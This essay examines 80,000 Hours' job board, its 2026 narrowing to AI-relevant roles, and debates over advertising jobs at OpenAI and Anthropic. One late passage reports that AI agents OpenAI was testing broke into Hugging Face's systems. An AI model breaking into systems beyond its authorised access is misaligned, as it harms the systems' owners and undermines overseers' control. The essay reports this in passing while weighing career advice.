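Barnes also considered whether the board would lose its audience. Since the first change in 2025, about 88% of its users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 4% on a balance of these and other jobs, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. He therefore did not expect the audience to shrink much, and said that even if it did, that would not justify listing jobs he thought less promising.

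The figures support his prediction but don't show what users would prefer if the board didn't favour AI jobs. When the data were collected, staff were already highlighting AI jobs and searching less for others, which probably reduced clicks on the others. Even so, about one user in eight (12%) still clicked on a balance of AI and other jobs or mostly on other jobs. The data don't show how many of these users were experienced enough for the change to matter.

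Barnes said the board should still list some jobs outside AI, though few remained, because the junior ones meet his standard through the training they provide. He also thought the change brought the board closer to the rest of 80,000 Hours, because it had been broader than the other services since 2025.

The strongest reason to keep the senior jobs comes from 80,000 Hours itself, which said in 2025 that adding jobs outside AI barely slowed the search for AI jobs. If that is still true, removing them saves little time and does good mainly when an undecided person sees only AI jobs and takes one. For a hospital manager who would never work on AI, the change only sends her to another website. Barnes seems to have been motivated more by honesty than by efficiency, since he wanted the board to reflect what he believed. He apologised to the organisations that would lose out and wrote that he hoped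 he was wrong.

### Where to find the other jobs

Barnes now links more prominently to three other job boards and has worked with the people who run them so that they can support the employers he no longer lists.

Animal Advocacy Careers covers jobs in animal welfare. Probably Good, a careers service that covers many causes, launched its own board in May 2024, partly to reach fields that existing boards covered less thoroughly (Probably Good, 2024). Its board has the widest range of the three. It highlights about a fifth of its listings, which are from organisations whose impact it is more confident about.

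The EA Opportunities Board is the newest source of full-time jobs. Students and young professionals used to run it as a list of internships and volunteering. The Centre for Effective Altruism took it over in early 2025 and added full-time jobs in April 2026. Hasselblad (2026) explained in *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* that the board took on its old niche when 80,000 Hours covered full-time jobs in all fields equally. In a survey, the board's visitors most often said they wanted full-time work, and 48% were not using the other popular boards. At one count, Effective Altruism's *opportunities board* had 164 openings in AI safety and policy, 125 in global health, 48 in animal welfare and 12 in climate change, including courses and internships.

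An organiser of the EA group in Cambridge found it a nuisance to send students to several boards. He asked why he should recommend anything besides the Opportunities Board, since it includes most of the full-time jobs from 80,000 Hours and most of those highlighted by Probably Good. Probably Good suggested its own board for people open to a wide range of work, the Opportunities Board for jobs where there is more confidence about the impact, and 80,000 Hours for AI safety and policy. Barnes broadly agreed and said the choice depends on whether a person expects transformative AI in the coming years. The organiser has a point, though, because a student with no opinion about AI timelines loses little by starting with the Opportunities Board.

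But the alternatives are much smaller. By July 2026 the Opportunities Board had about 7,900 visitors a month, up from 1,500 at the start of 2025, and about 45% of them, or roughly 3,600 people, clicked on an opening. Each of them would have to click more than 20 times a month to match the 80,000 monthly clicks that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2024. A health charity looking for a programme director can still advertise in the movement, but to far fewer people.

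### Which jobs are for impact and which are for training

A longer-running dispute is about what users think the board lists. In 2022 Yonatan Cale, who had built his own way of browsing the listings and shared it in *A new view for 80k’s job board (plus some features)*, was dismayed to learn that 80,000 Hours listed some jobs mainly for career capital. He had always thought the board was a list of high-impact jobs. He argued that many professionals already have their training and now want to do a lot of good. If they can't tell the two kinds of job apart, he said, they may leave a good employer for one that the staff recommended only as a place to learn.

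Cale was most worried about jobs at organisations that might do harm, including some AI companies. 80,000 Hours had suggested that people could sometimes improve such organisations from within. Cale pointed out that nobody tells applicants about this plan, and that many users arrive through search engines and advertisements with little knowledge of the movement. He wanted the board to list only high-impact jobs and to let people debate publicly whether a job qualified. The board offered a private feedback form, which he thought staff could too easily forget.

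In a Twitter poll, he also told people that the board included jobs meant to build career capital, with no way to tell which ones, and asked whether they had known this and whether it mattered. Of about 140 voters, 55% had not known and thought it important. The other three answers got about 15% each, so about 70% in total had not known.

The poll is good evidence that the misunderstanding was real, since nearly 100 people said they had not known, too many to dismiss as a few careless readers. It can't show how common the misunderstanding was among the board's users, because people chose whether to vote and those who felt misled had more reason to. Some voters may never have used the board. Voters also read that there was "no way to tell" before they were asked whether this mattered, which encourages them to answer yes. A random sample of 140 would have had a margin of error of about eight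 percentage points, but that calculation doesn't correct for self-selection. Asking users a short question just after they click on a job would have been much more informative, and 80,000 Hours could still do this.

In response to Cale's criticism, one young user said they were grateful for the training jobs and found them easy to recognise. Others doubted that somebody who couldn't judge a vacancy would do much good anyway. Cale replied that plenty of good software developers don't want to analyse an organisation's impact and rely on 80,000 Hours to do it for them. This seems right, since people consult an expert's list when they lack the time or knowledge to do the work themselves.

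One commenter asked why the staff could not at least tag each job as either "impact" or "career capital". The board's manager at the time answered that few jobs fit only one label, because the most useful jobs also teach a lot and a very capable person can achieve something even in a training post. A junior government job, for example, may consist of writing papers that nobody important reads, but still lead to a post with influence. Another commenter suggested a third label for jobs that serve both purposes, since whoever adds a job to the board must know why they added it.

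The staff later put career development jobs in their own category, tagged each listing and added a filter to remove them. These changes were in place by September 2023. Cale praised them and said his criticism was mostly resolved.

On 20 August 2026 he added a note that the board was misleading again. It still listed jobs that were not directly focused on the most pressing problems, but he now found this hard to discover because the explanation was in a tiny submenu. Barnes replied that he would not call the explanation hidden. Every such job carries a "Career development" tag, and the explanation appears both in a menu of problem areas that people often use and in the board's FAQ. He thought users benefited from seeing jobs that could prepare them for the most important work, such as a post at a cybersecurity firm for someone who wants to protect AI systems.

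Barnes is right that an attentive user can find this out, but the front page makes it less clear than it did in 2022, when a large heading explained that some jobs addressed pressing problems while others might build career capital. The heading on 80,000 Hours' *Jobs* now describes the vacancies as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems", and the option to exclude career development is under "Other filters". A newcomer could easily read this as a promise about every job on the list.

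Since the July 2026 change, the staff have listed junior jobs in global health and animal welfare mainly for the training. But these jobs belong to ordinary problem areas, and 80,000 Hours describes them separately from the "Career development" category. A user who filters out that category may therefore still see a junior job at a malaria charity and assume that the staff recommend it for the good it does. The old objection that nobody can separate these two reasons for listing a job no longer applies here, because Barnes has said that training is the main one. He promised in July to make this clearer on the board, and a few words on each listing would be enough.

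## What 80,000 Hours advises about working at a frontier AI company

The job board's pages on OpenAI and Anthropic link to 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), whose recommendation is "it's complicated". The staff think a job at one of these companies is the best option for some of their readers, but that some of the jobs could be extremely harmful. They favour jobs that directly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and advise against most of the others.

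### How the advice changed between 2023 and 2024

Benjamin Hilton wrote the first version, published in June 2023. 80,000 Hours then thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and it didn't feel able to say which was best. It thought capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, was probably harmful overall. But it expected many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, to do no harm or even some good.

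In May 2024 the staff decided to update the review, because events of the past year had made them more worried about these companies. OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he had regained control after employees threatened to leave. Several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, had then resigned. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but had reportedly not provided it. It had also made departing staff choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company.

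80,000 Hours published the new version in August 2024.

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | It's complicated | It's complicated |
| Jobs not aimed at reducing risk | Avoid certain ones | Avoid, unless you greatly trust the company |
| Differences between companies | No firm view | Concerns about OpenAI, and more about Meta |
| Changing the company from within | An advantage of the job | A bonus, but a poor main reason to join |
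| "Someone else would do it anyway" | Not discussed | Rejected |
| Expert surveys | Two | Three |

The second version makes the same recommendation, but readers now need a positive reason to take a job. Under the first version, they could take most jobs unless something was wrong with them.

### Reasons to join

80,000 Hours recommends four kinds of work at frontier AI companies: technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, writing and running the company's own safety policies, and information security. It thinks people in these jobs can reduce the danger even if their employer is increasing it overall.

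Some of this work can only happen inside a frontier AI company, such as protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Safety researchers can work elsewhere, but a company can offer them stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues.

Outsiders sometimes get good access too. The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 with data that almost no other outsiders had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Anthropic then redacted much of METR's report. Companies control outside researchers' access and much of what their own employees can publish.

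Career capital is the other big attraction. Staff learn where the technology is heading and meet many of the people who will shape it. They can use this elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who went from leading governance work at OpenAI to being chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. But governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire somebody who still owns shares in a company they have to judge.

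80,000 Hours also thinks a responsible company could do great good, and that almost any job there might then help. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, a set of rules for adding safeguards as models become more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year. To have this kind of influence, a company has to remain a leading developer, which means building the systems 80,000 Hours fears, and the staff call this a difficult tightrope.

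The review refers readers to an article on what a good company could do by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. A footnote discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours has since added a link to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), in which a former Open Philanthropy researcher explains his move to Anthropic to help shape Claude's character. Connections like these are part of the complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. They are a reason to want a second opinion from someone with no personal ties to Anthropic, though they don't make the advice wrong, and the review is hardly flattering about the industry.

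### Reasons to refuse

The main argument against joining is that these companies are trying to build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe, and most of their employees help them get there sooner. Salespeople do this too, since revenue attracts investment, which pays for larger models. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the share of such jobs was growing, with roles dedicated to helping customers adopt AI rising over a year from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's vacancies and from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's.

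80,000 Hours turns this into a rule of thumb that people should avoid a job if one of its main effects is to speed up transformative AI. It calls the rule "pretty reasonable" but allows exceptions.

- Some safety work speeds up AI and may still be worth doing. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models easier to control. It also made them much easier to sell.
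- Slower progress now could mean faster progress later. If researchers hold back while the world keeps making chips, they will have far more computing power when they start again, and society will have less time to adapt to each new model.
- A careful company that moves quickly might keep reckless ones out.

The last two exceptions are easy to abuse, because nearly everyone who works on capabilities can claim one of them. OpenAI has used the argument about chips, but 80,000 Hours points out that Altman was pursuing huge chip ventures at the time.

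The review also treats scaling up models as the work that speeds up AI most, and work on models after their main training as less of a concern. This was a fair guess in 2024, but much of the progress since then has come from reasoning training and from letting models think for longer. An engineer who works on these can't assume that their work has little effect on AI timelines.

A second worry is that people who join because they fear AI may come to fear it less simply because their colleagues are less afraid. In a May 2026 interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Benjamin Todd stressed the influence of peers and the need to keep questioning one's own motives. The evidence for this drift is mostly anecdotal, and selection could explain part of it, since people who are relaxed about AI are more likely to apply. Some employees become more worried instead, and public resignations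 are much easier to count than cases of people gradually losing their concern. Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years before resigning in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Pay makes leaving harder, particularly when shares vest over several years. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, was prepared to lose about 85% of his family's net worth to be free to criticise OpenAI, though he seems to have kept the money. Few people would do that, and it is hard for anyone to predict whether they would.

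### Whether someone else would do the job anyway

80,000 Hours argues that refusing a harmful job at one of these companies can make a difference, even though thousands of people apply. A company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the successful applicant will probably do more harm than the runner-up would. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the companies are short of good people, in which case each recruit adds to the total amount of work done.

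The second point matters more than the first, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Maya would contribute 100 units of progress a year to a frontier company and the runner-up for the job would contribute 80. If Maya takes the job and the runner-up leaves AI, she adds only 20 units. If the runner-up instead joins a rival that was short of staff and contributes the same 80 units there, Maya adds 100. So her effect could vary fivefold depending on what the runner-up does next.

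The higher figure is more realistic for a sought-after researcher, because rival companies would probably compete to hire the runner-up. The lower figure is more realistic for a job that hundreds of people could do about equally well, such as office administration. 80,000 Hours' argument is therefore weaker for ordinary posts than for technical ones that few people can fill. A company that pays a few star researchers huge salaries may still have no shortage of marketing staff.

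But the reasoning also applies to good work. If a company has so many applicants that it could easily replace Maya on its capabilities team, it might also easily replace her on its safety team. Anyone who uses replaceability to excuse the harm has to discount the benefit too, unless they can explain why safety staff are harder to find. 80,000 Hours does say that many of the safety jobs are hard to fill. It also still objects morally to doing harm that would happen anyway.

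### Two applicants

Tomasz protects a bank's payment systems, and a frontier AI company has offered him a job guarding its model weights. Joanna markets accounting software, and the same company wants her to promote its AI agents to small businesses. Both worry about AI and would earn much more there than they do now.

80,000 Hours recommends jobs like Tomasz's, and it guesses that securing powerful systems is useful regardless of how responsible the company is. He should still compare the offer with jobs elsewhere, such as at a government institute, where lower pay makes recruiting harder. He also needs to find out what he would do each day, because stopping spies from stealing a model reduces risk, while helping the company win the security certificates that large customers demand mostly supports sales.

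80,000 Hours advises people who take a job at a frontier AI company to keep in touch with people outside it who worry about AI. They should speak up about serious problems, though not about everything, and do their main job well, because colleagues listen more to strong performers. They should also watch for changes in their duties, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other roles. Most importantly, they must be able to quit. The 2023 version suggested savings of six to 12 months' expenses for any career, and a large new mortgage would be a bad idea.

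Speaking up can be harder on an employee than it sounds. After the 2024 update, one reader described reporting a bullying manager at a media company when he was 23. The company fired the manager, but the reader found it the hardest thing he had ever done and left at once. Another reader had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute and then faced intimidating meetings over trivial comments. Both doubted that many people could change a company from within unless doing so was one of their main reasons for joining.

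Joanna's job fails the rule of thumb. It mainly increases the company's sales, and marketing is on 80,000 Hours' list of roles to avoid unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good. She can't settle whether the company is a force for good by asking her future colleagues, since it tends to hire people who believe in it. She should look at how it spends its money and what deals it makes.

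The safeguards don't help Joanna much either. Savings and outside friends would make it easier to leave, but they wouldn't change what she does while she works there. She might hope to learn about AI and move into safety later, or to donate part of her salary. 80,000 Hours is wary of accepting harm now in return for good later, though it doesn't rule this out. Joanna also has an easier option, which is to learn much the same things by marketing AI tools for hospitals at a company that isn't trying to build AGI.

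### What the experts said

Before writing the first version, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full. On a rough count, four would avoid such work by default and seven were open to at least some of it.

The most useful disagreement is about how much one person matters. One expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the field by only 1/6,000. The expert thought this was small compared with the good a safety-minded person could do by gaining skills and influence. But most of those authors never worked on a frontier model. On a team of 60 people training one, a newcomer adds 1/60, which is 100 times as much. Another expert argued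 that a few top researchers account for a large part of all progress, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both advances safety and avoids speeding up capabilities.

The first expert also said that the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as funders. It doesn't fit 80,000 Hours very well either, because although one reader's decision may be negligible, the organisation advises thousands. Some critics say the steady flow of idealistic researchers into companies has weakened independent work at universities.

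An expert on the other side explained why lost time matters. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has five years after inventing AGI before somebody destroys the world with it. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, but they would need to have done the other half before AGI arrived, which would take 10 years. If capabilities work brings AGI forward by a year, researchers lose a year of this preparation. On these numbers even small accelerations are harmful, but someone who thinks researchers can learn little about safety until AGI is close would put the 20-year figure much higher and worry less about the lost years.

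One expert favoured taking a capabilities job to build skills only if the person kept friends who worried about AI. Another advised students not to "sweat it", since few student projects matter much. A third thought capabilities work at a large company was probably good if the employee improved trust between the major companies. This expert suggested that a 1% reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it would be enough, but that 0.1% might be too little. Applicants couldn't use this threshold because nobody could measure such a change.

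80,000 Hours chose the experts for their range of views, so the split doesn't show what the field believes overall. The experts may have been franker because they were anonymous, but readers can't tell which of them were working for an AI company. The review also relies on two later surveys but links to a write-up of only the first.

### The case for always refusing

Some people in AI safety advise everyone who asks against working at a frontier company, even on safety. They argue that safety teams do harm because the companies use most safety research to improve their products, and the rest reassures people, which makes it easier to justify building the next model.

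They also doubt the other reasons for joining. A newcomer who hopes to warn the public will probably not see the most sensitive information, can only blow the whistle once, and may wait too long for clear proof. A researcher good enough for a frontier company to hire can already do useful work elsewhere. No single employee can slow the race, because its pace depends on the most reckless competitor.

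The point about experience is strong for researchers but weaker for Tomasz, who can't guard a company's models while working at a nonprofit. The point about influence is mostly right, though employees have won concessions much smaller than stopping a dangerous training run. According to 80,000 Hours, current OpenAI staff who objected to the company's political activities obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments".

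The deeper disagreement is about whether today's safety methods could work on AI that is smarter than people. If they can't, safety staff are improving a product that will end in disaster, and almost nobody should work at these companies. If they might, keeping the most capable researchers away from the most capable models is unlikely to help. An absolute rule against these jobs therefore requires a lot of confidence that the methods will fail. The rule does have a practical advantage over 80,000 Hours' advice, because it leaves no room for people to rationalise taking a job for the large salary.

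Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar appeal that October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

### Newer and harsher advice

In September 2026 the review still described the leading companies "as of summer 2024", apart from small additions such as a note on OpenAI's legal restructuring. 80,000 Hours has put its newer views elsewhere. By March 2026 it said on its job board's OpenAI page that it did "not recommend almost any roles" there, with a possible exception for safety and security. By late November it warned on the page for Anthropic, which had come first in the safety scorecard that the review cites, that the frontier companies were racing to build AI that improves itself, and called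 this "gambling with our future". It now tells people to take even a safety job only if they have a confident case for its impact compared with their other options and have checked that case with other people.

Events since 2024 mostly support the change. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. That autumn Rob Wiblin criticised OpenAI for firing three safety researchers on what he considered weak evidence or none, and Google DeepMind for contracts that barred staff from ever criticising Google. In October, New York magazine interviewed eight former employees of the three companies. According to a Chinese account of the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), the former employees had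 known about the risks when they joined, but lost their trust in the people in charge.

Wiblin also asked everyone at these companies to reconsider whether their job was still their best opportunity. He thinks helping with capabilities looks worse than before and there is less and less need for help with purely commercial work, which makes Joanna's offer harder to defend than it was in 2024.

The alternatives have also improved. 80,000 Hours' *Will AI take power* reports that Coefficient Giving now offers $200,000 to $2 million to people starting AI safety nonprofits, without asking for early results, and has given $160 million to one new research centre. Much of this money is for researchers and founders. Tomasz could still reasonably take the security job, but he would first have to explain to somebody with no stake in the company why he would do more good there than at one of the outside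 organisations that check its safety claims.

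## The dispute over advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic

The job board gives readers a job's title, a short summary and a link to the employer's advertisement. Since 2023, critics have argued that this is a bad way to advertise jobs at companies that 80,000 Hours considers dangerous, and several have asked the staff to stop. An adviser, by contrast, can ask someone considering a job at OpenAI what they would do there and why they want it, and the career review gives readers pages of reasons for and against.

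Remmelt, a contributor to the EA Forum, was one of the first to object, writing privately to the staff in May 2023. The board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, and he thought some had little to do with it. OpenAI was hiring an IT engineer to support its Macs and audiovisual equipment, and a software engineer to build and deploy products. Anthropic was hiring a product manager, and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to work out how customers could best use its models. The board did not warn applicants about either company's record, and it described Anthropic as a safety company working on "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI. Remmelt guessed that more than half the board's users knew little about the companies' history.

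He published the complaint in February 2024, and added that some of the jobs looked like policy lobbying. That July, in the discussion of Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024), he recalled that the staff had twice referred him to their articles and removed one listing each time. One was for a software engineer on a team that handled human data. The staff explained that the job looked more like capabilities work than it had in the advertisement they first received. If so, an employer could change a job after the board had accepted it, and 80,000 Hours might not notice until somebody complained.

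Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of the career review, defended the remaining listings. He said working at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs. His review had described the companies as good places to build career capital.

Hilton's reply was consistent with the advice at the time, but it addressed only half of the complaint. An IT support job at OpenAI might have been good training for someone, but a user who found it under "AI safety" would naturally assume that it made AI safer. By then the board had a tag for jobs listed mainly as career development, though it is unclear whether these jobs had it. Remmelt had also suggested a simple improvement, a link beside each job to the review's advice on avoiding harm, which the staff could have added without changing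 their minds about any of the jobs.

### The case for removing OpenAI

Raemon, another contributor, published his post on 3 July 2024, after OpenAI's superalignment team had broken up. He wanted the board to drop OpenAI completely and EA conferences to stop giving the company a stand at their recruitment fairs. He would have dropped Anthropic too, but thought the case was less clear.

80,000 Hours had already started revising its review because of some of his evidence, including the computing power that OpenAI had promised the superalignment team and the agreements that stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI. Raemon stressed that the agreements were secret. Outsiders therefore couldn't take the silence of people who had left earlier as a sign that they were satisfied.

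He also cited former OpenAI board member Helen Toner. She said that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Sam Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said that Altman had given the board false information about safety processes and had lied to other members to get her removed. Several former employees had told Raemon, some publicly and some in private, that the company was not on course to handle AGI safely.

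Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI's leaders, but an applicant needs to know about a particular team. Raemon connected the two by pointing out that two waves of safety researchers had left, and that several people in the second had said they no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as AGI approached. He acknowledged that he knew somebody who had left with more mixed feelings, and that he respected a couple of people who still worked there.

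Raemon thought a newcomer could do good at OpenAI, but only with a definite plan, a firm sense of their own values and the ability to tell research that reduces the risk of catastrophe from research that improves the next product. 80,000 Hours can't select people for any of this by advertising on a public job board. He disagreed with its career review but was happy for it to stay, because it at least explained how to decide whether to join.

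Raemon found security jobs harder to dismiss, because somebody who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model does good even if the company's safety culture is poor. He still preferred to remove these jobs because he thought that OpenAI had exploited the EA movement and that finding good security staff should be the company's own problem. He admitted having no conclusive argument for this and soon stopped pressing it. He was right to stop, since refusing to help would do little to OpenAI, while stolen model weights could harm everyone.

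Raemon also tried to describe how OpenAI could return to good standing. He thought a new safety team or another public commitment wouldn't be enough, because the company could do the minimum needed to look good. An apology from Altman would count for little, but his departure would make Raemon reconsider. Raemon would also be somewhat reassured if other senior leaders acknowledged what had gone wrong, held Altman accountable and named real conditions under which they would change their plans for building larger models.

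Ben Millwood, another reader, doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry much about the job board. Raemon largely agreed. He had set conditions mainly to show that he was being fair and could change his mind, and he cared more about how the listings affected the movement's own judgement than about putting pressure on the company. The argument for removing the listings therefore has to rest on their effect on readers.

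### Telling a real safety job from a label

Conor Barnes, who manages the board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he said that a listing endorsed a job, not the organisation offering it. About a month earlier, he had stopped posting OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety. The only OpenAI jobs still listed were in information security and direct safety work, which were a small share of the company's vacancies.

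Barnes defended the security jobs and the safety research jobs on different grounds. He argued that even a reckless company wants to keep its models away from competitors, so OpenAI had its own reasons to let security staff do their work, and the world would benefit too. He accepted that safety researchers might well have little power and come second to the people building new models, but he still thought it good for talented people to do the research.

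Unlike the argument about security, the argument about safety research depends on OpenAI's leaders being trustworthy. If the company calls ordinary product work "alignment", a recruit who wanted to reduce risk will be improving the product instead. Raemon checked an Alignment Science job on the board for this problem. The duties included writing code to train models, running experiments and building interfaces for people to give feedback. The company also wanted somebody keen to "push the frontiers" of what language models could do. Raemon guessed, with 60% confidence, that it was really a capabilities job, and asked how Barnes would know.

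Barnes said that he had already declined to advertise some OpenAI jobs because he wasn't confident that they focused on safety. He was moving towards judging the rest by the team that was hiring.

| OpenAI team | Stated task | Barnes's view in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Making AI follow human intent even when people can no longer supervise it directly | Excited for people to work there |
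| Preparedness | Tracking and preparing for catastrophic risks | Good for people to work there |
| Safety Systems | Several, including finding unknown kinds of harm | Depends on the job, since safety work may blend into product work |

He said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team failed to publish relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal changed to give safety less weight. He did not expect the descriptions to be "straightforward lies".

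Raemon replied that OpenAI's broken promise about computing power showed how little its written statements could be trusted. He argued that the descriptions could mislead even if the company didn't lie. One team might study today's models and learn things that will help to control much more powerful ones, another might sincerely expect to learn such things and be wrong, and a third might use the word "alignment" because it makes good publicity. All three could publish the same description of themselves. He thought that 80,000 Hours has a duty to form its own view of the work when it recommends a job at a company that may be doing great harm.

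Raemon had also accused OpenAI of breaking its word by letting militaries use its models. He struck out that example after Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong and was otherwise one of OpenAI's harshest critics in the discussion, replied that the company had never promised not to work with militaries.

He was right on the main point, as the superalignment team's case shows. The team's stated purpose was safety, and it had published research only a few months before it broke up, so it would have passed both of Barnes's tests while OpenAI was withholding the resources it had promised. The tests can catch a team that does nothing or openly changes direction, but they are slow. A researcher could take a listed job and spend most of a year in it before Barnes could tell from the lack of publications that something was wrong.

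People who have worked on a team could tell Barnes much more, such as whether it gets enough computing power and whether managers keep moving its members to product work. He could probably find such people through 80,000 Hours' advisers and headhunters, who often talk to people in the field. In 2024 this would have been harder than it sounds, because OpenAI's former employees weren't sure how freely they could speak. Barnes thought the safety jobs could be very good. Habryka disagreed, because he thought the secret agreements had harmed both the researchers who signed them and the outsiders trying to judge the company.

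### The warnings

When Raemon wrote his post, the board's note on OpenAI described it as a leading company with teams working on alignment, policy and security. The note linked to the career review and described OpenAI as "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work". Peter Barnett, another reader, pointed out that readers who hadn't followed the news could take this as praise. Barnes admitted that he had written the note in a hurry and neglected to update it, and he changed it within two days.

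| Date | What the note on OpenAI told users |
|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | There are "considerations" to read about, and OpenAI's safety work is in the news |
| 5 July 2024 | 80,000 Hours recommends specific jobs there, but not necessarily others |
| 8 August 2024 | 80,000 Hours "posts" specific jobs; there are "concerns about doing harm" and about OpenAI's HR practices |
| March 2026 | 80,000 Hours has concerns about OpenAI's safety record and recommends almost none of its jobs |

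In August, Barnes also changed "considerations" to "concerns about doing harm" in the notes on Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He kept all the notes short because he thought people would skip longer ones.

The phrase "HR practices" was much too mild, because OpenAI had threatened to take back shares worth millions of dollars that employees had already earned. The note linked to a *Washington Post* article about a different problem, clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, welcomed the update but would have linked to a report on the threat to take back shares, because he would warn a friend about that.

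Elizabeth, another contributor, thought that a job board shouldn't advertise for any employer that had held its employees' pay hostage, especially without saying so. Jeff Kaufman, who worked on a biosecurity project, agreed that OpenAI had behaved terribly, but said that a bad employer can still offer an important job. He gave the example of vital government posts that pay very little. Elizabeth answered that low pay is written in the advertisement, while OpenAI's employees had learned about the threat only after years of work. Kaufman's principle seems right, but Elizabeth's point matters more for safety staff than for most people, because an employer that can threaten their savings can also make it expensive for them to warn the public.

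Nearly three weeks after the first change, Linda Linsefors wrote that she couldn't find the warning. She accepted that it might be there, but thought it should be obvious to somebody skimming the page, since most people skim.

### What readers take a listing to mean

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long involved in EA, doubted that disclaimers could solve the problem. 80,000 Hours is known for helping people to do good, and it does approve of many of the organisations on the board, so users will assume that it approves of the rest. He suggested dividing the board in two:

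1. One part would list only organisations that 80,000 Hours is happy to stand behind, where a new employee can do good simply by helping the organisation to succeed.
2. The other part would list any job that might do good, including jobs at organisations that 80,000 Hours distrusts. If possible, it would carry a different name.

The division matches a difference in what the employee has to do, although the job board gives both kinds of job the same "apply" link. A recruit at a good malaria charity can trust the managers and help with whatever needs doing, but one who thinks their employer is endangering the world has to keep judging what they are asked to do, which is much harder.

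Habryka was wary of treating readers as unsophisticated. He would rather 80,000 Hours list the jobs it thinks are best than leave some out because they look bad or are complicated to explain. But he liked the idea of separate sections, and agreed that a page should give a true impression whether people skim it or read it carefully.

Cotton-Barratt said he would view the existing board more favourably if a survey found that fewer than 10% of its users saw a listing as a kind of endorsement of the organisation. Kaufman thought the board's users were fairly sophisticated, but said he would change his mind if many turned out to be new to EA and inclined to ignore disclaimers. He would then hide the jobs that need careful thought behind an extra click. The two disagreed about how users interpret the listings, but would have accepted similar remedies.

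Nobody in the discussion had survey results. The closest evidence is a Twitter poll that Yonatan Cale ran in 2022. It concerned a different misunderstanding, about jobs listed mainly for training, but it suggests that many readers miss what 80,000 Hours explains in its FAQ. Since then, advertising and films have brought in a large audience with no background in the movement, which makes Kaufman's condition more likely to hold.

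80,000 Hours has also blurred the distinction. In the autumn of 2026, its website still filed its articles and interviews about Anthropic under the heading "Top-recommended organisations". The heading is probably left over from an earlier version of the site, and the newest item under it was an episode urging staff at frontier AI companies to reconsider their jobs. But a reader who took the heading literally would conclude that 80,000 Hours endorses Anthropic.

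Others in the 2024 discussion proposed removing OpenAI's logo from the board, or replacing its name in search results with "Harmful frontier AI Lab". Even Raemon thought that made little sense. Cotton-Barratt's division would do more to prevent misunderstanding, without insulting anyone. Apart from the work of sorting the employers, it's hard to see a good reason not to try it.

### Whether OpenAI needs the advertisement

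Elizabeth asked what the board added by listing the jobs, regardless of whether they were good. She argued that OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world, so someone who heard about its safety jobs only through 80,000 Hours was unlikely to make a difference there. The listing could also persuade people who already knew about the jobs but were unsure whether to apply, because it implied that 80,000 Hours approved. A disclaimer might even make a job look better, since readers could assume the staff would advertise something so dangerous only if it were very important.

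Although Kaufman defended the board's general approach, he couldn't name anyone whose plans would improve from seeing the safety jobs on it. He didn't object to dropping those jobs, but he also saw little harm in keeping them.

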